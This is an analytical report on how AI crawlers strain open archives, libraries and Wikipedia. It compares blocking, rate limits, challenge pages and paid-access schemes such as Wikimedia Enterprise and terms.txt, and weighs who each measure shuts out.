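The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thinks the IETF is heading in a dangerous direction. EFF (2026) accepts that AI bots can degrade sites or take them offline, and that some owners can't afford to upgrade. But journalists, security researchers, people who need accessibility tools and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. EFF fears that some countries might make preference signals legally binding, which would let website owners veto uses that are now legal. A separate submission to the IETF in November 2025 warned that such signals "can quietly restrict access" and discourage lawful uses.

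EFF objects more strongly to another IETF project, Web Bot Auth, which would let crawlers prove their identity with cryptographic signatures. EFF supports the aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them, but worries that sites will admit only approved bots and charge for approval, which would shut out researchers, archivists and small companies.

Site owners have a good answer to EFF's objection to preference signals. They can already refuse any crawler by name, or all of them at once, so a signal about purposes gives them no new power to exclude. It may even make them more open, because an owner who wants to refuse only training no longer has to close the whole site. Keller and Thomson also let recipients decide whether to follow a preference. EFF's objection has more force in Europe, where Article 4 already gives a refusal legal consequences.

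Wikimedia and CORE have both asked for better ways to identify automated visitors, and they could use signatures to let welcome programs in. But once the large companies' crawlers carry signatures, a busy administrator may be tempted to block all unsigned programs, including a graduate student's script.

Pattison and colleagues propose a rule that would allow for both concerns. Automated visitors acting for a user should declare who they are and what they want, and sites should restrict them only as much as needed to prevent concrete harm. An archive could then give signed crawlers a generous allowance and unsigned ones a smaller allowance that its server can bear. The student's script would take longer but still get the records.

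## What do blocks, rate limits and challenge pages stop, and whom do they shut out?

Crawler operators decide whether to obey robots.txt. A site owner who can't accept that has to refuse some of the traffic or find a way to serve it all. In January 2026, COAR published the website "Dealing with Bots", which describes the available measures and how well each works. Its main conclusion is that there is no "silver bullet", according to the announcement that Goldenberg-Hart and Shearer shared with librarians in *Dealing with AI Bots*. COAR expects repositories to keep dealing with both welcome and unwelcome bots, and expects many of both kinds to behave badly.

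| Measure | Cost to a small institution | What it handles best | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by name | Almost nothing | Crawlers that name themselves honestly | People using a chatbot to read the page |
| Blocking by address or network | Little money, much staff time | Swarms from one cloud company | Anyone who shares the addresses |
| Blocking by country | Little | Swarms concentrated in one place | Every reader there |
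| Rate limits | Little | A few very busy visitors | Schools and offices that share an address |
| Protection service | From nothing to thousands of dollars a year | Known crawlers and many disguised ones | Small programs and misjudged readers |
| Challenge page | Free software, some staff time | Programs that can't run a modern browser | Readers with old browsers, some search engines |
| Decoy pages | Some staff time | Programs that follow every link | Careful crawlers, if the decoy is badly marked |
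| More servers | A growing bill | Modest, steady growth in traffic | Nobody |
| Compulsory log-ins | Accounts to build and support | Most crawlers, for now | Casual readers and search engines |

### Names, addresses and countries

An administrator can block a crawler by name by telling the server to return a short error message to any visitor whose user agent string contains, say, "Bytespider". This takes a few minutes to set up and works even if the crawler's operator ignores robots.txt. It doesn't work if the crawler uses a false name, and Weinberg points out that it gives operators a reason to use one.

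*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 1,522 sites, 32% of those it studied, refused at least one of eight AI programs by name. About half of those sites refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only programs that fetch pages for users.

Some of those refusals were aimed at impostors. The researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that had blocked their own program when it called itself Claude-User. The real fetcher opened 77% of them and declined another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. The sites blocked it on only 2%. Large protection networks can check whether a visitor's IP address matches the name it gives, so they were mostly refusing visitors that claimed to be Anthropic's program without proof. A small archive that blocks the name on its own server, without checking addresses, would turn away the real fetcher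 too.

Administrators can block a single IP address, a group of 256 neighbouring addresses or every address that belongs to a company, whatever the visitors call themselves. One of Weinberg's respondents blocked all of Alibaba's cloud servers after concluding that hardly any welcome visitors came from there. That seems fairly safe, since few people browse archives from a rented server, although a researcher's script or a small aggregator might well run on one. Other respondents blocked troublesome addresses from only some parts of their collections.

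Blocking IP addresses is much less effective against swarms that use household connections. Weinberg heard of swarms from hundreds of thousands or even millions of addresses, some belonging to small regional internet providers. Providers often reassign such addresses, so a permanent block may affect somebody who has never run a crawler. Texas Digital Library, a consortium that runs repositories for universities in Texas, reports in *Battlebots for Repositories* (2026) that patterns in the traffic were fairly easy to see in 2025 but had become much harder to find by June 2026. The consortium had also tried and failed to solve the problem with Fail2ban, a free program that reads a server's logs and bans addresses that send abusive requests.

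Some administrators complain to the crawler's hosting provider instead. Weinberg's respondents found that this occasionally worked, mostly when somebody was abusing a large company's cloud service.

Blocking a whole country is the bluntest method. Respondents told Weinberg that they had refused all traffic, human and automated, from Singapore, Hong Kong and Brazil, which together have more than 220 million people. One respondent who saw a surge of traffic from Dublin refused only visitors from there without a proper user agent string, so that ordinary Dubliners could still get in.

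Past traffic is a poor measure of a country's need for a collection, because it counts only people who had already found it. Yet administrators who block a country usually argue that few of their readers live there. These blocks are also easier for crawlers to evade than for readers. A crawler's operator can rent addresses in another country, while a student in São Paulo would need to know what had gone wrong and have a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another place.

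### The trouble with counting requests

A rate limit caps the number of requests one visitor can make in a given time. It works well against the single address in India that sent CGSpace half a million requests, but poorly against the swarm at North Carolina, where each address made about ten requests a minute. To catch those visitors, the library would have needed a cap below ten requests a minute, and a student who opens a dozen search results in separate tabs would exceed it.

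The cap also treats each address as one person. Suppose 30 pupils at a school share an address and each opens a page every 20 seconds. The server receives 90 page requests a minute from that address, nine times the rate of one of North Carolina's crawlers. The strictest limits can therefore block a class while letting through a swarm of crawlers spread across many addresses.

This may be why the Texas consortium lists rate limiting among the measures that didn't work, at least in the version built into Dataverse, a research data repository program. Limiting whole groups of neighbouring IP addresses can work better, but then even more unrelated users share one limit.

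Limiting the operation that strains a server is often better than limiting visitors. White Rose, a group of libraries in the north of England, runs two repositories on a program called EPrints. In *Dealing with crawlers in ePrints*, a discussion begun by Allington-Smith (2026), John Salter of the University of Leeds explains that crawlers locked up the server by rerunning old searches from many different addresses. EPrints gained an option to stop such replays. At worst, this should make someone with a saved link type the search again.

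But it doesn't help with downloads. White Rose's two repositories send out about a terabyte a day, an average of roughly 93 megabits a second. Salter calls this "just silly", though he wants people to use the papers.

### Handing the job to a protection service

A protection service such as Cloudflare's puts its own network between visitors and the library's server. Because it handles requests to millions of sites, it can recognise an address that is causing trouble on other sites, and it can check whether a visitor's browser has the features expected of it. It then lets the visitor through, presents a test, or refuses access.

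A small institution may be able to get much of this for free. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes two of Cloudflare's options, one that blocks known AI crawlers and a free one that gives suspicious visitors a calculation to perform. However, the Texas consortium judged Cloudflare too expensive for its many sites. Texas A&M University uses it because the campus IT department offered it to the library.

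Weinberg's respondents mostly saw clear improvements. One respondent could still see swarms of crawlers on the Cloudflare dashboard, but none had harmed the site since it began using Cloudflare. Others worried that they could not independently check how well Cloudflare worked, that they would have to depend on it forever, and that its use by so many sites would make it worthwhile for crawler operators to defeat it.

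Installation can also go wrong. University College London tried to put its repository behind Cloudflare in late 2025 but had to undo the change because the service clashed with the repository's own log-in system. According to Allington-Smith, who manages the repository's content, administrators had to log in repeatedly and sometimes got stuck in a loop. The crawlers were still causing severe slowdowns in February 2026, and the university planned to try again.

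A single setting can also block search engines. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare customers who blocked training crawlers would, from September 15, also block Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, because those crawlers collect pages for both search and training. A library that had opted out of AI training could have disappeared from Google's search results. Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) explains that customers can now choose "Disallow AI Training", which blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but admits the three dual-purpose crawlers and asks them in robots.txt not to train on what they collect. The stricter "Block" setting also shuts out those three. The names are easy to confuse, and a librarian dealing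 with an outage might reasonably pick "Block".

It is harder to notice when people are blocked by mistake. One of Weinberg's respondents received a complaint from a school that couldn't open the collection because Cloudflare had classified it as a bot. The collection's version of the service couldn't exempt a single address, so staff could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. The respondent thought staff heard about only a small share of such cases.

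Studies have measured the effect of blocks on programs better than their effect on people. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) tested eight automated browsing set-ups on the same websites. Sites refused a plain scripted version of Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, 0.2% of the time on home pages and 10.4% of the time on the next five pages. Chromium's refusal rate was 21.6% on inner pages served through Cloudflare and 4.3% on other inner pages. Sites refused browsers driven by AI agents on only 0.5% to 1.0% of the Cloudflare pages.

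These were general websites, whose owners choose their own settings, so the rates for libraries may differ. Still, many researchers use a simple tool that the defences stopped more than 20 times as often as they stopped AI agents. An administrator who tested only the home page would have missed nearly all of this blocking.

### A challenge with 65,536 tries

Other institutions put their own test in front of the site. The older kind is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as picking out the pictures with traffic lights, which was supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Programs can now solve these puzzles too. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites one that passes every challenge of one common type with no more attempts than a person needs. Weinberg's respondents feared that the puzzles would unreasonably burden the readers they wanted, and picture puzzles are especially hard for people who can't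 see well.

A proof-of-work challenge tests the visitor's computer instead. The best-known version is Anubis, a free program used by many open-source software projects and some libraries. The site sends the browser a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the end and puts the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different output, so the browser has to try one number after another until the output begins with four zeros. It then sends that number back, and the site checks it with a single calculation.

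Each digit has 16 possible values, so the chance of four zeros is one in 16 × 16 × 16 × 16, or one in 65,536. The browser will need 65,536 tries on average. At 500,000 tries a second, that takes about 0.13 seconds, which a reader would hardly notice.

A crawler that had to solve a new challenge for each of a million pages would need about 131,000 seconds, or 36 hours, of processor time. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, the total would be $1.80, which is not much of an obstacle to a company that trains AI models.

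The cost is usually even lower, because visitors don't solve a challenge for every page. A visitor who passes gets a token that opens the site for a while, by default seven days in Anubis. A crawler that keeps its token can fetch a million pages in that week after 0.13 seconds of computing. If the operator spreads the job over 200,000 addresses and each one solves its own challenge, the total is about seven hours of computing, or 36 cents.

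In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy did a similar calculation for every site using the software. He measured about two million tries a second on Google's smallest cloud computer, and used the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as a stand-in for the number of sites. At that rate, the machine would take about six minutes to get a week's pass to all of them.

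Making the challenge harder still costs crawlers little, but it makes readers wait longer. With five zeros, the challenge takes 16 times as long. A crawler's bill for a million separate challenges rises to about $29, and the ordinary reader waits two seconds. A reader whose old phone is ten times slower waits 21 seconds on average, and because the search time is random, about one wait in twenty will last over a minute. Ormandy concludes that the burden falls mostly on people with little computing power, and reports many complaints from users of limited devices.

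Yet Anubis has worked well for many sites. In *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a discussion among open access publishers, the operators of the Finnish platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi report that Anubis cut their traffic by 60% to 70% within a few months, with no reports of real visitors being kept out.

The challenge probably stops crawlers by requiring JavaScript rather than by making them do the calculation. Many crawlers are simple programs that download pages without running any code. Archiveteam's *Anubis*, written by volunteers who save copies of websites, gives this as the reason that the Anubis tool stops the most common AI scrapers. It adds that most scrapers that can run JavaScript don't support the modern features Anubis uses. An operator can get past this by running a full browser, which takes far more memory and processor time per page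 than a simple download. This also takes more computing than the challenge itself, but operators seem increasingly willing to do it. The Texas staff reported in June 2026 that browser challenges were still working, though less well than before.

If so, the people most at risk of being shut out are those whose browsers resemble a simple crawler because the browsers are old, run on unusual devices, or have JavaScript switched off for security. Ormandy couldn't reach the Linux kernel's mailing list archive because he wasn't using a desktop browser. Screen reader users with up-to-date browsers should have less difficulty than with a picture puzzle, since there is nothing to solve, but there seem to be no solid figures on this group.

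Duke Libraries' *Impact of bots* advises readers who get stuck to allow cookies, update or change their browser, turn on JavaScript, or connect through Duke's VPN. If none of that works, they can fill in a form, which staff usually answer within five working days. This is decent help for a Duke student, but someone elsewhere probably can't use the VPN and may not wait that long to look at one photograph.

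The administrators who install these programs know the drawbacks. Ryabitsev, who maintains the kernel archive that Ormandy was trying to read, wrote that he hated the idea as much as his users did but that "all other options are currently worse". One of those options was to depend on a particular company. Anubis is free and leaves the site in control, but the Texas staff, who also considered it, noted that it comes with little support.

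### Decoys, more servers and log-ins

Decoy pages rely on crawlers following every link. The site owner adds a link that people can't see, then blocks any visitor that follows it or serves that visitor an endless supply of worthless pages. Welcome crawlers follow links too, so the owner should list the decoy in robots.txt to warn off the ones that read it. The owner should also hide the link from screen readers. Blocking an address that follows the link does little against a swarm in which each address makes only three requests. If a library's own server produces the worthless pages, the decoy also adds to its load.

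Adding servers doesn't shut anyone out, and an institution that rents computers from a cloud company can sometimes do it in a few clicks. But it costs money, and the software often needs reconfiguring before it can use the extra capacity. Texas A&M added capacity when its repository began crashing every night, and later moved to Cloudflare. At the Texas session, someone asked whether libraries that buy servers for crawlers are simply subsidising big technology companies. That is a fair question, but the extra servers also benefit a library whose own readers need faster pages.

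Compulsory log-ins should stop most crawlers, which mainly collect public pages. Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to use them, even if accounts were free. Some doubted that the effect would last long enough to justify the work, and one had many partners whose automated systems weren't designed to log in. Their larger objection was that they had put the collections online so that anybody could see them. They were most willing to consider log-ins for sensitive material, including items from Indigenous communities, and for newly transcribed handwriting that would be especially useful for training AI.

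Pressure to require a log-in may come from outside the library. A manager at Wayne State University in Detroit writes that her IT department first asked the library to consider limiting its digital collections to the university (message forwarded to colleagues in Ohio by Carissimi, 2026, in *Dealing with increased bot traffic on Omeka sites?*). It has since looked at rate limits and restrictions by country. Limiting access to the campus would be a very effective defence, but it would exclude almost everyone in the world.

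### Google Scholar at the door

Repositories trying to stop AI bots have accidentally blocked services that bring them readers. In July 2025, staff at Google Scholar, Google's search engine for research, told the makers of DSpace, one of the most widely used repository programs, that more and more repositories were blocking its crawler in this way. A public DSpace ticket by tdonohue, *Provide DSpace tools or better documentation regarding managing aggressive bots / harvesters*, records the report and asks for shared advice so that each site doesn't have to work out its own defences. In March 2026, a repository manager asked on a mailing list, *Why is Google Scholar not indexing DSpace repositories?*, and the reply again listed bot defences among the possible causes.

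COAR's survey found the same thing a few months earlier. Amell quotes its report, which found that some measures were clearly "impeding access to the repositories by other more welcome actors", including individual people. No one has published a count of how many repositories have cut off an aggregator, or for how long. A repository can easily miss that it has done this, because nothing breaks when its papers stop appearing in an index and fewer people visit.

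The usual remedy is an allowlist, a list of programs that may skip the tests. The OAPEN Library, which hosts open access books, uses Cloudflare and Anubis together and keeps an allowlist for scholarly indexes, search engines and AI tools used in research. Somebody has to keep learning of new services, find out which addresses each one uses and keep the entries current. Anubis needs this upkeep too, and Techaro's *Anubis*, the program's own description, warns that installing it will probably stop some search engines from indexing the site.

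Allowlists also favour services that are already well known. Cancellieri, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Access to Open Repositories in the Age of Generative AI*, describe managers who feel they must either risk being overwhelmed or block every crawler except Googlebot and a few established indexes such as CORE and La Referencia. They consider neither option acceptable. Two of the panel's members work for CORE, which depends on access to repositories, but the panel's concern about newcomers is reasonable, because CORE itself might have struggled to get started if every repository had kept such a list.

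Common rules would let a new index apply once instead of writing to hundreds of librarians, but none exist yet. OpenAIRE's *Addressing the Impact of AI Bots on Repositories* (2026) announced a working group that first met in May 2026 and is due to make a recommendation by the end of the year. Among other things, the group is considering shared hubs where AI systems could collect papers without visiting each repository.

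### Do closed sites hurt the public more than AI companies?

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, thinks that people who used to defend the open internet are now cheering its closure because they dislike AI companies. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), he argues that this will give the largest technology companies more power and make the internet less useful for everyone else. Models learn from billions of items, so even his site's 80,000 articles are worth very little to any one of them. When a site closes itself off, its readers lose everything on it, while an AI company loses almost nothing. He particularly objects to rules that stop AI tools from fetching a page for a user. His own editing tool checks the facts in each article against a list of sources he gives it.

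Much of the evidence on programs fits his argument. Anthropic's real fetcher could open most of the pages that blocked a researcher's program using its name. Google Scholar could ask DSpace for help, which a two-person project probably couldn't do as easily. Cloudflare blocks programs it hasn't verified by default, and Lee and Becker acknowledge that such trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". Researchers who study the web also lose data. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups and found that 7% to 15% of sites quietly withheld their normal pages, 82% of the time because of bot detection. Of the published measurement studies it surveyed, 83% didn't report how much they had missed.

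His argument is weaker where a block does stop the large companies. Cloudflare's training settings apply to crawlers from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which generally use their real names. The harm to human readers may also be small at many sites, if the Finnish journals are typical. But a report of no complaints is weak evidence, because a reader who can't get past the first page may not know whom to tell.

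The main difficulty with Masnick's argument is that it is mostly about owners who close sites to keep AI companies from benefiting. Many libraries would be happy for the companies to have the material and are trying to stay online. The Scholarly Kitchen compares them to a library that a flash mob occupies every day. Patrons can't use it, and staff can hardly keep the mob out without keeping patrons out too. When a site goes down, nobody can use it, including the researchers and small aggregators Masnick wants to protect.

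McGill's repository used to crash every hour. If each crash had lasted five minutes, about 8% of readers would have found it down. A challenge page that wrongly stopped 1% of readers would have been a much better choice. But readers who meet a crash can return later, while those whose browsers fail the challenge will probably be blocked every time, and some of them have no other device.

The effect of a block or challenge depends a good deal on how much of the site it covers and how long it stays on. A library could set challenges only on searches with several filters, which crawlers overuse and readers seldom need, and leave the records and scans open to everyone. A collection with one three-minute swarm of crawlers a day could switch its challenge on when the load rises and off afterwards, though it would need software to monitor the load. Either approach would leave a student's script,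 an old tablet and Google Scholar unaffected most of the time. Neither would help White Rose much, because requests for its papers make up a large part of the load.

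## Can paid access or separate channels for machines sustain the commons?

Filters can cut White Rose's download traffic only by refusing programs and readers the libraries would like to serve. If machines are to receive whole collections, somebody has to pay for the delivery. At present, most of that money comes from the universities, governments and donors who already paid for the collections.

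Search engines also copied these sites, but they sent readers in return. Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request by the number of visitors its products send back, and *terms.txt* collects the results. Ordinary search engines request about five pages per visitor. Anthropic's crawlers requested 286,000 pages per visitor in January 2025, 38,000 in July 2025 and fewer than 2,000 in July 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI's figure was in the high hundreds, and that of Perplexity, an AI search company, was about 190. For every 100,000 pages requested, an archive could expect about 20,000 readers from a search engine but, at 2,000 pages per visitor, only 50 from Anthropic.

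These ratios probably make AI companies look worse than they are. People who click a link inside an app often arrive with no record of where they came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest here, because it sells tools for charging crawlers. The latest drop in Anthropic's ratio came as the company split its crawling among separately named programs. But a 400-fold difference is too large for these problems to explain.

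Wikipedia's 8% fall in human pageviews probably has several causes. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Lost visits matter because some readers become editors or donors. In an April 2025 post excerpted by The Living Library, Mueller and colleagues wrote that Wikimedia relies on attribution to attract new participants, but that automated reuse had grown "largely without sufficient attribution".

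Wikimedia now mentions the cost of automated traffic when it asks for money. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes an appeal to British readers that cited rising hardware costs. Critics pointed to the foundation's reported $328 million in assets. Their objection is reasonable, since Wikipedia is unlikely to go offline soon for lack of servers. But the foundation's assets don't settle whether donors should pay for AI companies' copying, and few archives are nearly as wealthy.

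### What the companies owe

One answer is that AI companies owe very little, because open licences permit reuse. Wikipedia's contributors agree that anyone may reuse their text, even commercially, if the reuser gives credit and keeps adaptations under the same licence. Much of what archives put online is out of copyright. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, object that contributors can't allow public uses while refusing corporate ones. That's true, but open licences are useful largely because nobody has to prove good motives before using the material.

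Wikimedia doesn't claim that copyright entitles it to payment for AI training. On October 29, 2026, it asked a federal judge in New York for permission to file a brief in the copyright case that news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, and that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a copyright "use" at all. But it argues that the exception likely doesn't cover a chatbot that fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers, so the chatbot has to follow the licence. Wikipedia's licence requires giving credit and keeping the material open. By early November the judge hadn't said whether he would accept the brief.

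AI can also bring knowledge to people who would never have visited the site. Thurrott's *Wikipedia Announces New AI Partnerships With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and More* quotes a statement in which Wikimedia credits its commercial partners with helping volunteers' work reach "billions". Wikimedia had an interest in praising the partnerships it was announcing, but the claim is plausible. A student who doesn't read English can ask a chatbot about a subject that only English Wikipedia covers. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI could translate collections and improve their catalogue descriptions. An archive exists so that people can learn from its holdings, and where they do so shouldn't matter too much.

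The case for charging crawlers is stronger when the charge is for delivery. An open licence gives a company the right to copy a scan, but it doesn't oblige the archive to send two million scans at whatever speed the company likes. A crawler that copies slowly costs the archive almost nothing, and its operator probably owes only what the licence requires. A crawler that shuts out readers makes other people bear the burden of its copying.

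Noroozian and colleagues ask how much the hosts of open collections subsidise AI development. Besides server bills, they count the energy used to serve crawlers and the work of checking AI-generated text that people add to shared sites. They also point out that no single owner could receive compensation. Volunteers wrote Wikipedia, for example, but the Wikimedia Foundation pays for its servers. A claim for server costs is easier to settle than a claim to a share of AI profits, because the host can show its bills.

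### Downloads and interfaces

An archive can often serve machines with far less computing by offering its records as a bulk file instead of building a page for each one. A catalogue of a million records, each with two kilobytes of text, fits into a two-gigabyte file, which the server can prepare once a month and send out like any other stored file. Crawling the same text would make the server build a million pages.

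A programming interface suits users who need only part of a collection or its latest changes. Many repositories support one called OAI-PMH, which lets an aggregator request every record added or changed since its last visit.

Libraries can also prepare datasets themselves. In 2025, Harvard's library released the text of almost a million out-of-copyright books. A library that does this can describe what the dataset contains, leave out sensitive material and host the files somewhere other than its own server.

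The Dutch data archive DANS has tried a different approach, using chatbots that answer questions about particular collections (Scharnhorst, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information*). The program finds relevant documents in the collection and gives them to a language model, which keeps the answer close to the archive's own records and lets a reader check it against them. This won't satisfy a company that wants to copy those records.

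Responding to Wikimedia's traffic figures, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison said he thinks companies have "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when it offers so many bulk downloads (Willison, 2025). He is right about the text, but Wikimedia's standard downloads are mostly text, and much of the growth in its traffic came from images and video. A monthly file is also no use to a chatbot that needs the current version of a page.

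The economics are worse for smaller sites. A general-purpose crawler can visit 10,000 archives without anyone learning how each one works. If an engineer paid $100 an hour needed two hours to find, download and convert each archive's dataset, collecting all 10,000 would cost $2 million. Crawling saves the AI company that money, and the archives pay for the extra load. A crawler that only follows links may also never find the dataset, because there is no standard place to announce one.

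Interfaces for machines can be overloaded too, as Wikidata's query service was, so they need limits on heavy use just as websites do. Mueller and colleagues reported rapid growth in automated requests through scraping, interfaces and bulk downloads alike.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

In 2021, Wikimedia announced Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for heavy users. Customers receive Wikipedia and its sister projects in a consistent format, with contractual guarantees of service. The articles remain free to everyone, and customers pay for speed, volume and convenience. The service also extracts tables and references, which scrapers have often handled badly, and this gives companies a reason to prefer it to crawling.

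Google became Wikimedia Enterprise's first paying customer in June 2022, when Wikimedia Enterprise (2022) also promised the Internet Archive full access at no cost. In January 2026, *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller firms. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list, but they may still be paying, because customers can remain anonymous.

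The prices are mostly secret. Wikimedia Enterprise offers monthly snapshots and 50,000 individual requests a month for free, and asks customers who want more to talk to its sales staff. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* notes that the parties disclosed no financial terms.

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report*, the service earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before, and spent $4.4 million. It had 13 commercial customers on its paid tier, an average of about $640,000 in revenue each. That average is rough because the 13 include organisations on trial and some that pay in kind. A few large companies may well supply most of the money.

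Google was paying Wikimedia more than two years before libraries first publicly warned about crawlers, although Khattar and Kostakis write that Wikimedia began to pursue such deals only after crawler traffic became unsustainable. The paid service therefore wasn't simply an emergency response to AI crawlers, and it took several years to cover its costs.

By June 2024 it had accumulated losses of about $3.2 million, which the next year's profit more than covered. In that profitable year, internet hosting made up only about 11% of its costs, and staff nearly half. To copy this model, a small archive would need people to build the service, sell it and answer customers' questions, and somebody willing to finance the early losses.

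Enterprise supplied about 4% of the foundation's revenue. The foundation says its contracts have helped reduce the burden of scraping on the public site, but it doesn't say by how much. They haven't ended the problem, as the Wikidata outage in May 2026 showed.

### Charges per crawl, terms.txt and licensing

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a site allow, charge or block each crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that has to pay receives an HTTP 402 ("Payment Required") response, and Cloudflare handles the payment. The service began as a private trial in July 2025 and was still in testing in September 2026. There seem to be no published revenue figures.

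In July 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was changing its payment system so that a site earns money when its material appears in an AI answer. The company considers the number of fetches a poor guide to value. The change may suit a newspaper whose stories people often ask about, but it would suit most archives badly. If a crawler requests a million obscure letters and chatbot users never ask about them, the archive would pay to serve the letters and earn nothing.

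Luke Hogg and Tim Hwang of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accuse Cloudflare of exploiting fear of AI and object to concentrating control in one intermediary, according to Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web*.

*terms.txt* proposes a system that any site could run itself. The owner publishes a file that lists, for each part of the site, whether crawlers may visit for search, training, archiving, research or as an agent, and at what price. The crawler signs its request cryptographically and declares its purpose. The server checks the signature and any payment, then sends either the page with a signed receipt or a 402 message with the price. The example file charges $0.002 per request for training on articles and $0.01 for an agent reading premium pages, and it gives archives free access to the articles. In tests on one processor, the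 system added between 0.2 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request, much less than it takes to build a typical catalogue page.

So far it is a prototype by one independent researcher, Rajarshi Chowdhury, who acknowledges its limits. A signature shows who declared a purpose, but not that the declaration is true. Once a page leaves the server, no protocol can control how the company uses it.

The example file also contains a large loophole. It gives unsigned visitors free access to the articles, since ordinary readers' browsers don't sign their requests. A crawler that identifies itself and declares that it is collecting training data pays $2 per thousand pages, but it could avoid the charge by posing as a browser. The owner could close the loophole by requiring signatures from everyone, but that would shut out ordinary readers. Charging crawlers on a public archive therefore still depends on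 the same imperfect blocks and challenge pages.

Licensing deals don't require counting requests, but a library usually has less to license than a publisher because it doesn't own the copyright in most of its collection. It can sell good scans, descriptions and reliable delivery, but it risks selling too much. Noroozian and colleagues note that commercial firms already claim exclusive rights to use some digitised public-domain books for AI training. An archive that signed an exclusive deal of this kind would be charging for material that is legally free to use.

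A paywall charges readers as well as crawlers. A newspaper can reasonably do that, but an archive would be selling its readers something that its funders had paid to make public. Requiring free log-ins instead would at least avoid charging readers.

### Two million requests

Suppose an archive receives two million crawler requests a month, which add $1,500 to its costs. If every crawler pays, the archive can recover the money by charging $0.75 per thousand requests. If it can identify and charge only 5% of the traffic, it has to recover the same amount from 100,000 requests, at $15 per thousand.

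| Share of requests that pay | Price per thousand needed to recover $1,500 |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.75 |
| 37.5% | $2 |
| 7.5% | $10 |
| 5% | $15 |
| 1% | $75 |

The $2 and $10 rows match the example prices in *terms.txt*. At $2 per thousand, the archive breaks even only if more than a third of the traffic pays.

At $15, each paying crawler covers the cost of its own request and 19 others. This free riding gives honest companies a reason to disguise their crawlers too. If half of the paying traffic does so, the price for the rest doubles to $30, which gives them a stronger reason to switch.

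Now suppose the archive finds a way to block the 95% that won't pay. If costs fall in proportion, the remaining crawlers cost it $75 a month, and the fair price drops back to $0.75 per thousand. The payments then bring in only $75 a month, because blocking has already removed most of the cost. Charging at cost therefore does little for a small archive even when blocking works, and when blocking fails, the price is too high for anyone to pay willingly.

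To raise useful money, the archive would have to charge more than its costs, and for that it needs bargaining power. Its annual loss is $18,000, a small fraction of what Wikimedia's average Enterprise customer pays. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would also lose little by going without the archive, as Masnick argued about his own site. If five companies split the $18,000, each would owe $300 a month, and a lawyer's fee for reading the contracts could easily use up the first year's income.

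Wikipedia can bargain because nearly every company that trains a language model wants a complete, current copy of it. A small archive might have similar bargaining power if it held, for example, most of the surviving recordings in a particular language. But communities may have good reasons not to sell such material at any price.

### How the schemes measure up to Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom found that long-lasting community-run fisheries, forests and irrigation systems tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring, sanctions that started small, and a say in the rules for the people who had to follow them. Noroozian and colleagues want to apply her ideas about boundaries and sanctions to the digital commons.

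A knowledge commons can limit heavy use while keeping the knowledge open. Wikimedia Enterprise does this with a free allowance of 50,000 requests a month. Limits are harder to apply on Wikimedia's public sites because most visitors are anonymous. At a 2025 session, Wikimedia staff discussed known accounts and a programme for trusted bots, but said they didn't want to make everybody log in. Under such a scheme, a volunteer could register a program for a larger allowance, while readers carried on as before.

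Crawlers are harder to monitor than boats in a fishery, where fishermen can see whose boat is on the water. Wikimedia needed about five months after the Wikidata outage to say publicly that OpenAI's agents had been on its sites. The receipts that *terms.txt* proposes would give an archive and a cooperative company a record of every signed request, which would help them settle disputes, but the receipts would not cover crawlers that never sign.

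Sanctions have the same weakness. An archive can slow a crawler down, then refuse it for a day, then ban it, which is close to the graduated penalties Ostrom described. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that Wikimedia already throttles certain scrapers and charges companies such as Google and Meta. Losing good access would be a real penalty for those companies, but it would have little effect on a swarm that uses each address for three requests.

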